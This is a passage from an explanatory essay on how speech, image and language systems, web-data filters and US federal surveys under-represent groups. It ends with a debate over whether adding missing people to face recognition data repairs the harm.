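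Stuttering also raises the question of what a correct transcript is. If someone says "you're you're you're a bully", the intended sentence is "you're a bully", but a word-for-word transcript includes the repetitions. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 systems against both kinds of transcript in *What Counts as an Error?*, using 3,430 clips of people who stutter.

| System | Error rate, intended words | Rank | Error rate, every word spoken | Rank |
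|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

Someone dictating an article would probably prefer Canary, while a speech therapist who needs to know where a patient stutters would prefer the CTC system. Most researchers publish a single score and often don't specify which transcript they used. More recordings would not supply this missing measurement. The researchers reported no results for fluent speakers, so the table compares the systems with one another but doesn't show how much worse they are for people who stutter.

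### Household objects in poorer countries

Object recognition software names the things in a picture. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), all at Facebook, tested publicly available systems on pictures of household items from a wider range of countries than the usual datasets cover. The systems did relatively poorly on items common in countries with low household incomes. From the mistakes, they suggested two main reasons. Some items, such as dish soap, look different from place to place, and others, such as toothbrushes, appear in unexpected surroundings, such as outside a bathroom.

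A follow-up study, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), compared pictures of the same kinds of object from homes with different incomes. Roofs, ceilings and diapers were among the objects that differed most. Diapers differed in colour, shape and texture, while pictures of toilet paper differed partly in their backgrounds.

The label "dish soap" already exists, so the problem is most likely missing pictures of dish soap as it looks in poorer homes. Counting soap pictures would not reveal this, just as counting women would not reveal a lack of women with short hair. The 2019 test was of finished systems, so it can't show whether more pictures from poorer homes would have closed the gap.

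### Gender identity in US federal surveys

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy to recognise only two sexes. It required agencies to remove forms and other messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". In the government's view, sex is biological and official documents should not recognise gender identity.

Agencies then removed questions from their surveys and forms. In *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, Bouton and Redfield (2026), of the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that about 360 data collections, including 36 national surveys, lost at least one question or answer option on sexual orientation or gender identity over the following year. Of these, 338 lost a measure of gender identity. At least 60 lost a measure of sexual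 orientation, although the order did not explicitly require this. Agencies made 300 of the changes through requests for "non-substantive" changes, which avoid the usual public comment period.

The institute's researchers favour collecting this information, but they worked mainly from government documents. The government has also confirmed individual cases. In *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (NPR, 2025), a spokesperson for the National Center for Health Statistics said the centre had changed its health survey to comply with the order.

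*Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, goes through three surveys question by question. The agencies responsible for all three cited the order when they asked for permission to make the changes.

| Survey | Main change | What new data can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| National Health Interview Survey | Removed the gender identity question, which had been there since 2022 on an experimental basis | Health and insurance coverage of transgender adults |
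| Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey | Removed the gender identity question and replaced "sex assigned at birth" with "sex" | Health and care of transgender people on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Removed the questions on gender identity and sex assigned at birth, which had been there since 2016 | How often transgender people are victims of crime |

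Interviewers for all three surveys still ask transgender people about their health or about crimes against them, but the answers now go into the totals for men or women. The surveys lack a category for transgender people, as did the 1,000-person test, in which annotators had to label people "man" or "woman".

Asking for both sex at birth and gender identity lets analysts find people whose two answers differ. If a survey asks only one of these questions, a trans woman may answer "female", and nobody could tell that she is trans. The government aims to record biological sex, yet the Medicare and crime surveys dropped the question that asked about it most directly. The Medicare survey now asks for a person's sex without explaining how to answer, so a trans respondent could reasonably give either answer.

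The crime survey's managers paused and then restored a question that asks victims whether they think prejudice about gender identity was a reason for the crime. Analysts can still count the crimes that victims attribute to such prejudice, but they can't calculate the rate of these crimes among transgender people, because the survey no longer records how many of its respondents are transgender.

Private surveys are unlikely to replace the lost data because they rarely have enough transgender respondents. KFF estimates that over two million US adults, or roughly 0.8%, are transgender, so a survey of 10,000 adults would include about 80. If 20% of them were uninsured, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Combining five years of the same survey would reduce it to about four. The Medicare survey had too few transgender respondents in its first year to give a reliable estimate,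 and removing the question ended the chance to combine years. Some states could fill part of the gap. Massachusetts, for example, added gender identity to its own part of a national health survey in 2007, according to SHADAC, a centre for state health data.

Other agencies merged categories. The National Youth Tobacco Survey used to offer options such as "gay or lesbian", "bisexual, pansexual, or queer" and "asexual". It now offers only "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual", according to Bouton and Redfield. Analysts can still compare the two groups but can no longer see differences within the second, a problem Star warned about with leftover categories.

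The removal of these questions is the strongest case of erasure among these examples, because officials knew about the category and took it out. A government may decide which categories its surveys use, but these surveys had already been asking the questions, so the alternative is known. Restoring the questions would make new estimates possible, though nobody could recover the missing years. The Census Project's *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* (2026) adds that the order contradicts decades of research on how to measure sex and gender.

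### Where the comparison with faces fails

These cases differ from gender classification in how testers know the correct answer.

| Data | Main thing missing | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Sample, and records of skin type | A biopsy |
| African American English | Probably sample | A human transcriber |
| Stuttered speech | Measurement | Depends on the use of the transcript |
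| Household objects | Probably sample | The ordinary name of the object |
| Federal surveys | Category | The person answering |

Keyes's objection to assigning gender from the outside doesn't apply to diagnosing a skin lesion. A biopsy can show whether it is cancer, and patients don't lose authority over who they are when software gets the answer right. The surveys also differ from gender recognition software because people described themselves, so removing the questions took away the kind of data that Keyes prefers.

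Benjamin's warning that better recognition can increase surveillance also applies less strongly to a tool that patients choose to use. Black users of speech recognition have more to gain than to lose from accurate dictation. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". According to Mojarad and Tang, users change how they speak so that the software will recognise them.

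Speakers do not always choose to use speech recognition, however. Koenecke and colleagues warn that employers may use it to assess job interviews and courts to transcribe hearings. An inaccurate transcript could hurt someone who never asked for one. A more accurate transcript would reduce that harm, but the person would still have no say in how others use it. Answering a survey also carries a risk, since a record that someone is transgender could reach people who would misuse it.

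Medicine also differs in how many people from each group a fair dataset should include. Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, so a dataset that matched the population would contain few examples of it on dark skin. Daneshjou's team got around this by searching the records of Black, Hispanic and Latino patients for biopsies, then matching those patients with lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini had earlier done something similar by choosing parliaments in Africa and the Nordic countries for her test set. Neither test set resembles the general population, which is why each has enough people with dark skin to measure how well a system works for them.

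## How do text filters and language models leave groups out?

Language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, learn from huge numbers of web pages. The skin cancer datasets probably had few pictures of dark skin from the start, but a group can appear in the raw web pages and still be left out later. Developers filter the pages before training, and a filter may remove more of one group's writing than another's. Even when the training text covers a group, the trained model may rarely mention it.

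### How a blocklist works

Developers have trained several large language models on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a dataset of English web text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 with and without some of its filters, so we can see what one filter did.

The text came from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some filters removed very short lines and pages with fewer than five sentences. Another kept only pages that software classified as English with at least 99% confidence. The blocklist removed any page that contained a listed "bad" word even once.

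| Version | Pages | Tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so a long medical article probably runs a greater risk of removal than a short post.

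The list includes "porn", "sex" and slurs against gay and Black people. It was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. A crude list does little harm there, because a user who gets no suggestion only has to type a few more letters, but when it is used to filter training data, it removes whole pages.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages and the filter's word list includes a slur for gay men. Some gay men use the word for themselves, and others quote it when they write about being bullied.

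| Pages | In the collection | With the slur | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of gay men | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Gay men's own writing | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 |

The blocklist removes 160 pages, and 60 of them are not abuse. It halves the abuse but misses every hateful page that avoids the slur. It also removes 30% of gay men's writing, which falls from 2.0% to 1.4% of the collection. The list checks only whether a word is on the page, not who is using it or why. A person who read the 160 pages could usually tell which were abusive, but nobody can read the 30 million pages that the C4 blocklist removed.

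### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law or politics. Some of those pages may still have been offensive, since a cluster about politics could include hateful writing.

They also estimated each page's dialect, using software trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data about race and ethnicity.

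| Most likely dialect | Share of pages that the blocklist removed | Share of the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2.0% |

The blocklist removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English. But the dialect was already rare, at about 0.11% of pages before the blocklist (calculated backwards from the table) and 0.07% after it. Most of the shortage therefore came from the web itself or from the other filters, whose effect on dialects Dodge and colleagues didn't measure. The figures don't mean that Black Americans wrote only 0.07% of the pages, since many people who speak the dialect write web pages in standard English.

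The 42% figure may be too high because software that learned dialects from tweets could treat slang or swearing as a sign of African American English. Some pages would then be counted as African American English because they contained the kind of word that the blocklist removes.

Among identity words, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The rest were the kind of page the filter was meant to catch.

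### How a similarity score works

Filters for image collections often use a score instead of a list of words. Software that recognises or generates pictures needs images paired with descriptions. On the web, the description is usually alt text, which site owners attach to images for people who use screen readers. Much of it is missing or is only a word like "blank", so dataset makers have a good reason to filter it.

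Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied the filter in DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets. The filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and English texts. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length. Its training pushed the lists for matching pairs to point in similar directions. The filter then calculates

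similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* is the image's list and *b* is the text's. The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. DataComp's makers kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, which meant a score above 0.243 for the version of CLIP that Hong and colleagues tested.

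A high score means that CLIP's training associated this kind of image with this kind of text. An accurate description can therefore fail the filter if it is in a language that was rare in CLIP's training data. Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs and compared pass rates across groups.

In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of those passed the filter. Overall, 30% of pairs passed, which means that only about 20% of the non-English pairs did. Filtering therefore raised the English share of the collection from 35.5% to about 57%. Western European languages such as Spanish and Dutch had the next highest pass rates. Websites from non-Western countries also lost more of their pairs. Among pairs with English text, this gap was smaller but sometimes remained.

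Image-text pairs whose text included words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than pairs with other identity words. CLIP's developers had not trained it to detect offensive content, so the filter was not simply another blocklist.

The researchers also used Amazon's Rekognition, the product in Buolamwini's follow-up audit, to label gender in about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of the group that was already smaller. Rekognition's labels are unreliable for some groups, but a second method also found a lower pass rate for women (25%) than for men (28%).

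Smaller groups did not always lose more of their images. The researchers grouped the same faces by race by comparing them with a database of people who had stated their own race. Images in the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups. The filter passed 35% of Black men's images and 29% of Black women's.

Hong and colleagues say these differences don't prove that a person's group caused an image to fail. Websites about one group may have better alt text. Whatever the cause, the finished dataset has a different mix of people from the raw one.

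DataComp favoured filters whose output produced better results on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. If a benchmark has few pictures from a group, developers have little reason to notice that a filter has dropped that group, as with a skewed face benchmark.

### Does keeping out abuse mean losing minority text?

Developers have strong reasons to filter web data, which contains material that almost nobody wants in a training set. LAION-5B, a dataset built with the same CLIP method, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. People have also used image generators to make fake sexual pictures of celebrities and schoolgirls.

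Existing filters miss some sexual content. DataComp's makers removed what their software recognised as sexual content before they applied CLIP. Hong and colleagues checked about 400,000 of the remaining image-text pairs and found 4,104 from websites that a commercial service classed as adult or violent. They read the text of these pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit. The CLIP filter, which was not designed to remove such content, removed all but 11 of the 211, or 95%. But Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 250,000 explicit texts would still get through in DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

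The C4 evidence is mixed on whether developers must choose between safety and minority text. Most of the removed pages were not largely sexual, so a better filter could probably have kept many of them. But most of the sampled pages that mentioned lesbians or gay people were offensive or sexual. If the developers had kept them all, a model would have learned about lesbians partly from pornography, which would do little for lesbians who want models to reflect their lives.

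The conflict is therefore worst for a filter that only matches words. Software that analyses the whole page could do better, but it has biases too. Hong and colleagues cite research in which hate speech detectors were more likely to label African Americans' writing as offensive. They also cite a study which found that the filter used to pick high-quality text for the language model GPT-3 favoured text from larger, wealthier and urban schools.

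Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data and expect models trained on C4 to work worse on text by and about minorities. Neither they nor Hong and colleagues compared models trained with and without the removed material, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Which countries and cultures models mention

Researchers study a model's output by counting who or what appears in it and comparing the count with a baseline, a standard for what the output should look like.

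Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, gave ten language models the start of a sentence, such as "I live in", and calculated how likely each of 127 countries was to come next. Their baseline was each country's share of English speakers, because the models had learned from English text. They counted a country as erased if this share was more than three times the probability that the model gave it. Each erased country then adds

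*p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

to the model's erasure score, where *p* is the country's share of English speakers and *q* is the model's probability. A country with 5% of the speakers and a probability of 1% would add 0.05 × log 5, or about 0.08.

When the results were averaged over 955 wordings of the sentence, all ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. Another 17 countries were erased by at least one model, and 105 by none. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The test leaves out countries with no available count of English speakers, many of them in central Africa.

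Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in C4. Pakistan and Nigeria have two of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, but for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, C4 had only about six hosted in Pakistan and three in Nigeria. Companies often host websites abroad, so these figures understate how much Pakistanis and Nigerians write online.

A country can also appear often but be described narrowly. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, asked PaLM, a Google model, for 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Three raters marked the topics in each one. Only 21% of the descriptions of African cities touched on culture, a lower rate than for cities in Europe, North America or Latin America. The descriptions of African cities were also more likely than those of cities on any other continent to discuss the economy.

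One of the five prompts, which produced a fifth of the descriptions, asked directly about the city's culture. If PaLM answered that prompt as asked, the 21% figure means it hardly ever raised the culture of African cities on its own. The researchers acknowledge that the raters, who were contractors in India, may have lacked the knowledge to judge every description well.

The researchers also collected 280 answers from the newer PaLM 2 to questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?"

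| Region | Share of answers that mentioned it | Most common city, as a share of the region's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London (100%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi (68%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech (60%) |
| Western, Central and Eastern Africa | 0% | None |

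Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up in PaLM 2's 280 answers. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so PaLM 2 might occasionally suggest Lagos or Nairobi. The table also shows that a region can come up often while nearly all of its cities are missing. Southern Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

### Which people models write about

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI, all but two of them white. For each of three common language tasks, more than 84% could think of a way the software might harm nonbinary people. In one example, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to was given a sentence about Alice Smith and her soccer team, followed by "They scored the most goals of any player".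 It linked "they" to the team rather than to Smith.

The researchers then examined the training data. English Wikipedia had over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only about 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", which some nonbinary people use as pronouns. Even these small counts overstate pronoun use, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" mostly a Polish word.

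Researchers tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on pairs of sentences. The first might say that Alex went to the hospital for "xir" appointment, and BERT had to fill in the missing pronoun at the start of the second. It chose correctly 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze". "Xe" and "ze" weren't in BERT's vocabulary, so they resemble the genders missing from a label scheme. The result for "they" is different because BERT had that word in its vocabulary.

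Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short stories in late 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work or in relationships, and didn't mention race or gender. They inferred race from first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. A name could count partly towards several groups, so each Maria counted as 72% Latino. For each group, they calculated

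representation ratio = share of characters ÷ share of the US population.

For White characters, the typical ratio was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. For other racial groups, it ranged from 0.22, for Middle Eastern or North African characters in workplace stories, to 0.66. The 0.22 is less certain because the census had no separate category for this group, so the researchers used other data. Nonbinary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and only ChatGPT 3.5 made at least 0.5% of its characters nonbinary.

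Minority characters appeared much more often when the prompt called for someone who needed help. In the school stories, Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times. Sarah was a struggling student 5,939 times and a star 10,925 times. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and a star student called John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. A count of Latino characters in these stories would have suggested that the models no longer left them out.

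Some of the researchers' other figures are less reliable. They report that Claude 2.0 was 1,309 times as likely to present a Latino boy as struggling than as a star. A ratio that large must depend on very few star students, which makes it fragile in the same way as the ratios in Buolamwini's thesis.

Companies also use models to write personas, short profiles of imaginary users that help designers think about their customers. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Pranav Venkit and others that compared over a thousand such profiles with self-descriptions by 141 people in the US. Venkit's team compared how varied the two sets of text were and concluded that the generated profiles could erase people. The 141 people reflected the US mix of race and gender, so the findings apply only there. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by human-computer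 interaction experts who had little experience of writing them. Readers found the generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more stereotypical and unrealistically positive. A designer could therefore prefer the generated personas without noticing whom they misrepresent.

All of these counts, apart from those in the persona studies, are for models from 2023 or earlier and shouldn't be read as results for current ones. More recent work reports similar problems without measuring how common they are. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people who use generative AI, one participant said the images she made for social media usually showed a white man unless she specified otherwise. A Black participant said the answers she got about her diabetes didn't relate to her. In an example from Liu and colleagues (2026), someone asked Claude and ChatGPT for three female deep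 learning researchers, and both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man.

### What should a model be compared with?

The choice of baseline can decide whether a study finds erasure. Schwöbel and colleagues scored GPT-NeoX, one of their ten models, against two baselines: the number of English speakers in each country, and how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-NeoX.

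| Comparison | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX against English speakers | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX against its training text | 0.08 |
| Training text against English speakers | 0.46 |

The model looks badly skewed in the first comparison but hardly skewed in the second. In the third, the training text is as far from the population as the model is, so the model probably picked up the skew from the text. The researchers point out that this is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model on different text.

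Comparing a model's output with its training text is a useful way to find where a skew came from, but a poor way to judge whether the skew is acceptable. If a filter had removed every page that mentioned Nigeria, a model that never mentioned Nigeria would still match its training text.

Another of their results shows that the size of a model's error depends on the baseline. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Measured against the number of English speakers, the model is off by a factor of about 35. If it should treat the two countries equally, it is off by a factor of nine. If most of its users were Canadian and we wanted it to reflect them, it might not be off at all, a possibility that Liu and colleagues raise.

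| Baseline | A task that it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | Writing many stories about "an American" | Official counts may lack a category for the group |
| Users | Advice for a known group of customers | People whom the product serves badly may stop using it, and then no longer count |
| Equal treatment | Describing the culture of different cities | Groups differ in size, and some differences in treatment are reasonable |
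| Source text | Summarising or translating a document | It can't reveal what the source itself left out |

Qadri and colleagues don't state a baseline for their city descriptions, but Liu and colleagues infer that it was equal treatment, with as much about culture for African cities as for European ones. That baseline is reasonable, because every large city has a culture to describe. It works less well for travel advice, where it would mean suggesting Micronesia as often as Southern Europe to people who like museums. A fairer complaint about the travel answers is that London was the only city in Northern Europe that PaLM 2 suggested.

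The population baseline makes sense for Shieh and colleagues' study because the researchers asked for stories about Americans and collected thousands of answers to each prompt. We can't use it to judge a single story, since a story about two White siblings erases nobody by itself. The problem appears only when nearly all the stories are like it.

The correct output is harder to dispute when the user's request sets the standard. A list of female researchers shouldn't include a man, whatever share of researchers are women. Similarly, BERT should have used "they" for someone the previous sentence called "they", however rare that usage was on Wikipedia.

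A model could also match its baseline and still portray a group badly. Suppose Maria appeared in a model's stories as often as the census would predict, but nearly always as the student who needs help. Her representation ratio would be 1, but by Engelmann and Susser's standard the stories could still be unjust if they made it harder for Latino students to take part in school as equals. To judge that, researchers would need to know which roles the characters had and how the stories affected readers. Shieh and colleagues counted the roles, but they relied on earlier psychological research for the effects on readers and did not test their own stories on anyone.

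## Does adding the missing people repair the harm?

Adding pictures of dark skin closed the accuracy gap in two skin cancer programs, so this remedy can work where people want an accurate result, as patients do. Buolamwini, Keyes and Benjamin disagree about whether it helps with systems that many people would rather avoid, such as police face searches and software that guesses gender.

### Buolamwini's case for inclusion

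In her 2016 TEDx talk, transcribed on Amara, Buolamwini attributed the white mask episode to the training data, because software has trouble detecting faces that differ a lot from the ones it learned from. She said the good news was that people make training sets, so they can make "full-spectrum" ones.

She also worried about the police, and Benjamin quotes her asking what happens to innocent people if nobody improves these systems and police keep using them. In Boston magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Has a Race Problem, and We Need to Fix It*, she says that the communities police are most likely to target are also the least represented in the data. Developers assemble the training data and police assemble their own galleries, so a group can be scarce in the training data and common in the galleries.

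Police have arrested people whom software confused with someone else. Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI* counts at least four Black men and one woman arrested this way in the US. The Algorithmic Justice League gave its first Gender Shades Justice Award to Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in front of his family.

Better data could help people like him, but only up to a point. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 passers-by, and the police want ten of them. The software spots all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 100 people. About 91% of its alerts are then wrong, even though it was right about 99% of the innocent people. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) reports a false-positive rate of 91% for the South Wales police, which is also the share of alerts that were wrong. The force had stored the faces of more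 than 2,400 people whom its software had misidentified. If better data reduced the false flags tenfold, the software in the example would flag ten innocent people, and half its alerts would still be wrong.

### Keyes's case against it

Keyes replied in April 2019 with *Counting the Countless*, an essay in Real Life. It grew out of a request from a group of nonbinary people in Seattle for a talk on how to get involved in data science. Keyes told them that data science was "a profound threat to queer existences".

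The argument starts from legal scholar Dean Spade's idea of administrative violence, in which institutions set narrow gender categories and require people to fit them in order to get basic services. Keyes gives the example of a trans person who wants to change the name on a phone account. The phone company asks for a new ID, the government asks for proof that the person is trans, and a doctor asks for particular symptoms. By the end, several offices have a permanent record that the person is trans.

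Keyes then borrows the term "data violence" from the data ethics scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann to describe the same kind of harm when it happens through data systems, including those of private companies. Analysts need neat categories, so they have to drop or merge whatever doesn't fit. When critics point out who is missing, the people in charge collect more data.

Keyes illustrates this last step with health insurers that track customers' food purchases. Keyes shops at a small corner store that doesn't share its data, and buys fried chicken about once a month from a place that might share its data. The insurer would conclude that Keyes eats only fried chicken. Keyes predicts that the insurer, if told of the problem, would put a sensor in the corner store.

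Keyes thinks Buolamwini's remedy of adding the missing people has the same flaw. Keyes argues that software that recognises Black faces better makes police surveillance more effective, and that gender recognition exists to impose a narrow view of gender. Keyes concludes that reform only makes violent systems "more efficiently violent".

This conclusion is too sweeping. Retraining the skin cancer programs was a reform, and it made them better at finding cancer in people with dark skin. Using the word "violence" for both a wrongful arrest and a YouTube recommendation also makes it hard to tell how serious a particular harm is. Keyes's argument is much stronger for gender recognition, where the label scheme itself is at fault.

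Keyes also complains that a later paper on diverse data "did not mention the constrained view of gender these systems take". Keyes doesn't name the paper, but credits Buolamwini's first study with noticing the problem. The complaint would be unfair if applied to her work in general, since *Gender Shades* and her thesis both acknowledge the limits of using two gender labels. In May 2019 Buolamwini told Congress that labelling faces by race and gender can "rob individuals the agency of self identification", and cited Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines*.

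Keyes still has a point about the audits, because a company could have reached 100% accuracy on them without changing how its product treated nonbinary people.

### Included in what?

Benjamin accepts that inclusion and accuracy are worthy goals "in the abstract". She asks what it means for someone to become easier to identify when the people identifying them treat them unjustly. She concludes, "Inclusion is no straightforward good but is often a form of unwanted exposure".

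She also challenges Buolamwini's concern for innocent people, because she thinks institutions help decide who counts as a criminal. If so, a correct match can be harmful too. For example, Hassein (2017) notes in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* that Baltimore police used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death in 2015, and better software would have found more of them.

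Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, wrote this two years before Keyes's essay. He supports the Algorithmic Justice League's goals in the abstract, but doubts that Black people would benefit from software that reliably identifies them. He suggests demanding a ban on police use of the software, and developing glasses and other tools that confuse it.

In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, the writer and photographer Zoé Samudzi responds to the claim that better software would reduce wrongful arrests. She argues that accurate software would not fix the main problem, because police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description". She repeats the doubtful story that South Africa used Polaroid's flash button for passbooks, but her argument doesn't depend on it. She also accepts that automation can help disabled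 and elderly people.

In *Terms of Inclusion* (2021), Hoffmann examines the language of inclusion. She argues that companies that promise to include people keep the power to decide who is included and on what terms, and that they can present a harmful system as improved without asking whether it should exist. A company could therefore sincerely want to be fair and still leave the people in its data with no say.

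Buolamwini asked about false matches, while her critics are also concerned about correct ones. Better data reduces false matches and can increase correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the police use the matches.

### Does poor software protect anyone?

Bad facial recognition software is a poor defence against surveillance, though this doesn't weaken the case for a ban. Hassein hopes that Black people can gain "some temporary advantages" by being hard for the software to recognise. They could if its mistakes were mostly missed matches, but the NIST and British laboratory tests both found more false matches for Black people. Even at the strictest British threshold, the software missed only a slightly larger share of Black volunteers than of White ones.

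A second worry is that police will use a more accurate system more often. For searches where the right person isn't in the gallery,

innocent people flagged = number of searches × false match rate.

With 1,000 searches and a 10% false match rate, police would flag 100 innocent people. If better data cut the rate to 1% and police then ran 5,000 searches, they would flag 50. Searches would have to increase tenfold to cancel out the improvement. The number of correct matches would rise too, which Buolamwini's question leaves out.

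The evidence is mixed on whether improving face recognition software leads to more use of it. IBM and Microsoft improved their products after the first audit and later stopped selling face recognition to the police, so better accuracy did not commit them to that market. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, campaigners and lawyers have also used the research to resist face recognition. But Britain's Home Office responded to evidence of bias by buying a more accurate algorithm, and police searches continued, as Keyes would expect.

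### What Buolamwini asks for now

Keyes and Benjamin criticised a position that Buolamwini had already broadened. In *Artificial Intelligence Has a Problem With Gender and Racial Bias* (2019), published two months before Keyes's essay, Buolamwini calls for "full spectrum inclusion", by which she means that marginalised communities should help to develop and govern AI. She also calls for a moratorium on police use of face analysis.

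In her testimony that May, Buolamwini said that balanced datasets can make models more accurate but that nobody should assume they will fully close the gaps. She pointed out that the companies in her second audit still did worst on darker-skinned women. She asked Congress to halt police use of face analysis until lawmakers had adopted rules developed with the communities affected. She also wanted companies to get people's explicit consent before using the technology in consumer products.

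Buolamwini had already tried voluntary commitments through the Safe Face Pledge, which she launched with a research centre at Georgetown University. It asked companies to commit to reducing bias and preventing abuse. Three had agreed to sign by February 2019, but many of the best-known vendors declined, and she told Congress that companies had shown they were unwilling to regulate themselves.

Buolamwini's campaign has since turned to airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scans travellers' faces to check their identity. *Comply To Fly?*, by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, draws on reports from hundreds of travellers at 91 US airports. The TSA presents the scans as voluntary, but many travellers experienced them as mandatory. One traveller who declined a scan in Seattle reported that an officer called them stupid. Another, in San Francisco, waited about ten minutes while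 staff looked for the right tool.

| Finding among the travellers surveyed | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| TSA officers had not told them of their rights | 99% | Fight for the Future's *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports* |
| Did not know they could opt out | 74% | Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) |
| Saw no opt-out information or signs | 56% | University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* |
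| Unable to opt out, or too uncomfortable to do so | 51% | Fight for the Future |

These figures can't be applied to all air travellers. The League collected the reports through a campaign that told people about their right to opt out, so people with strong views or bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. Still, the accounts show that a legal right to refuse can be hard to use. According to the League's *Comply To Fly?* summary, more than 250 airports had scanners by June 2025, and there were plans for 430.

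Buolamwini and her co-authors want the TSA to stop its facial recognition scans. If Congress later approves a scanning programme, they want it to scan only travellers who opt in. Their position doesn't depend on the scanners' accuracy, which is also uncertain. According to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*, the TSA has not disclosed results by race, gender or age.

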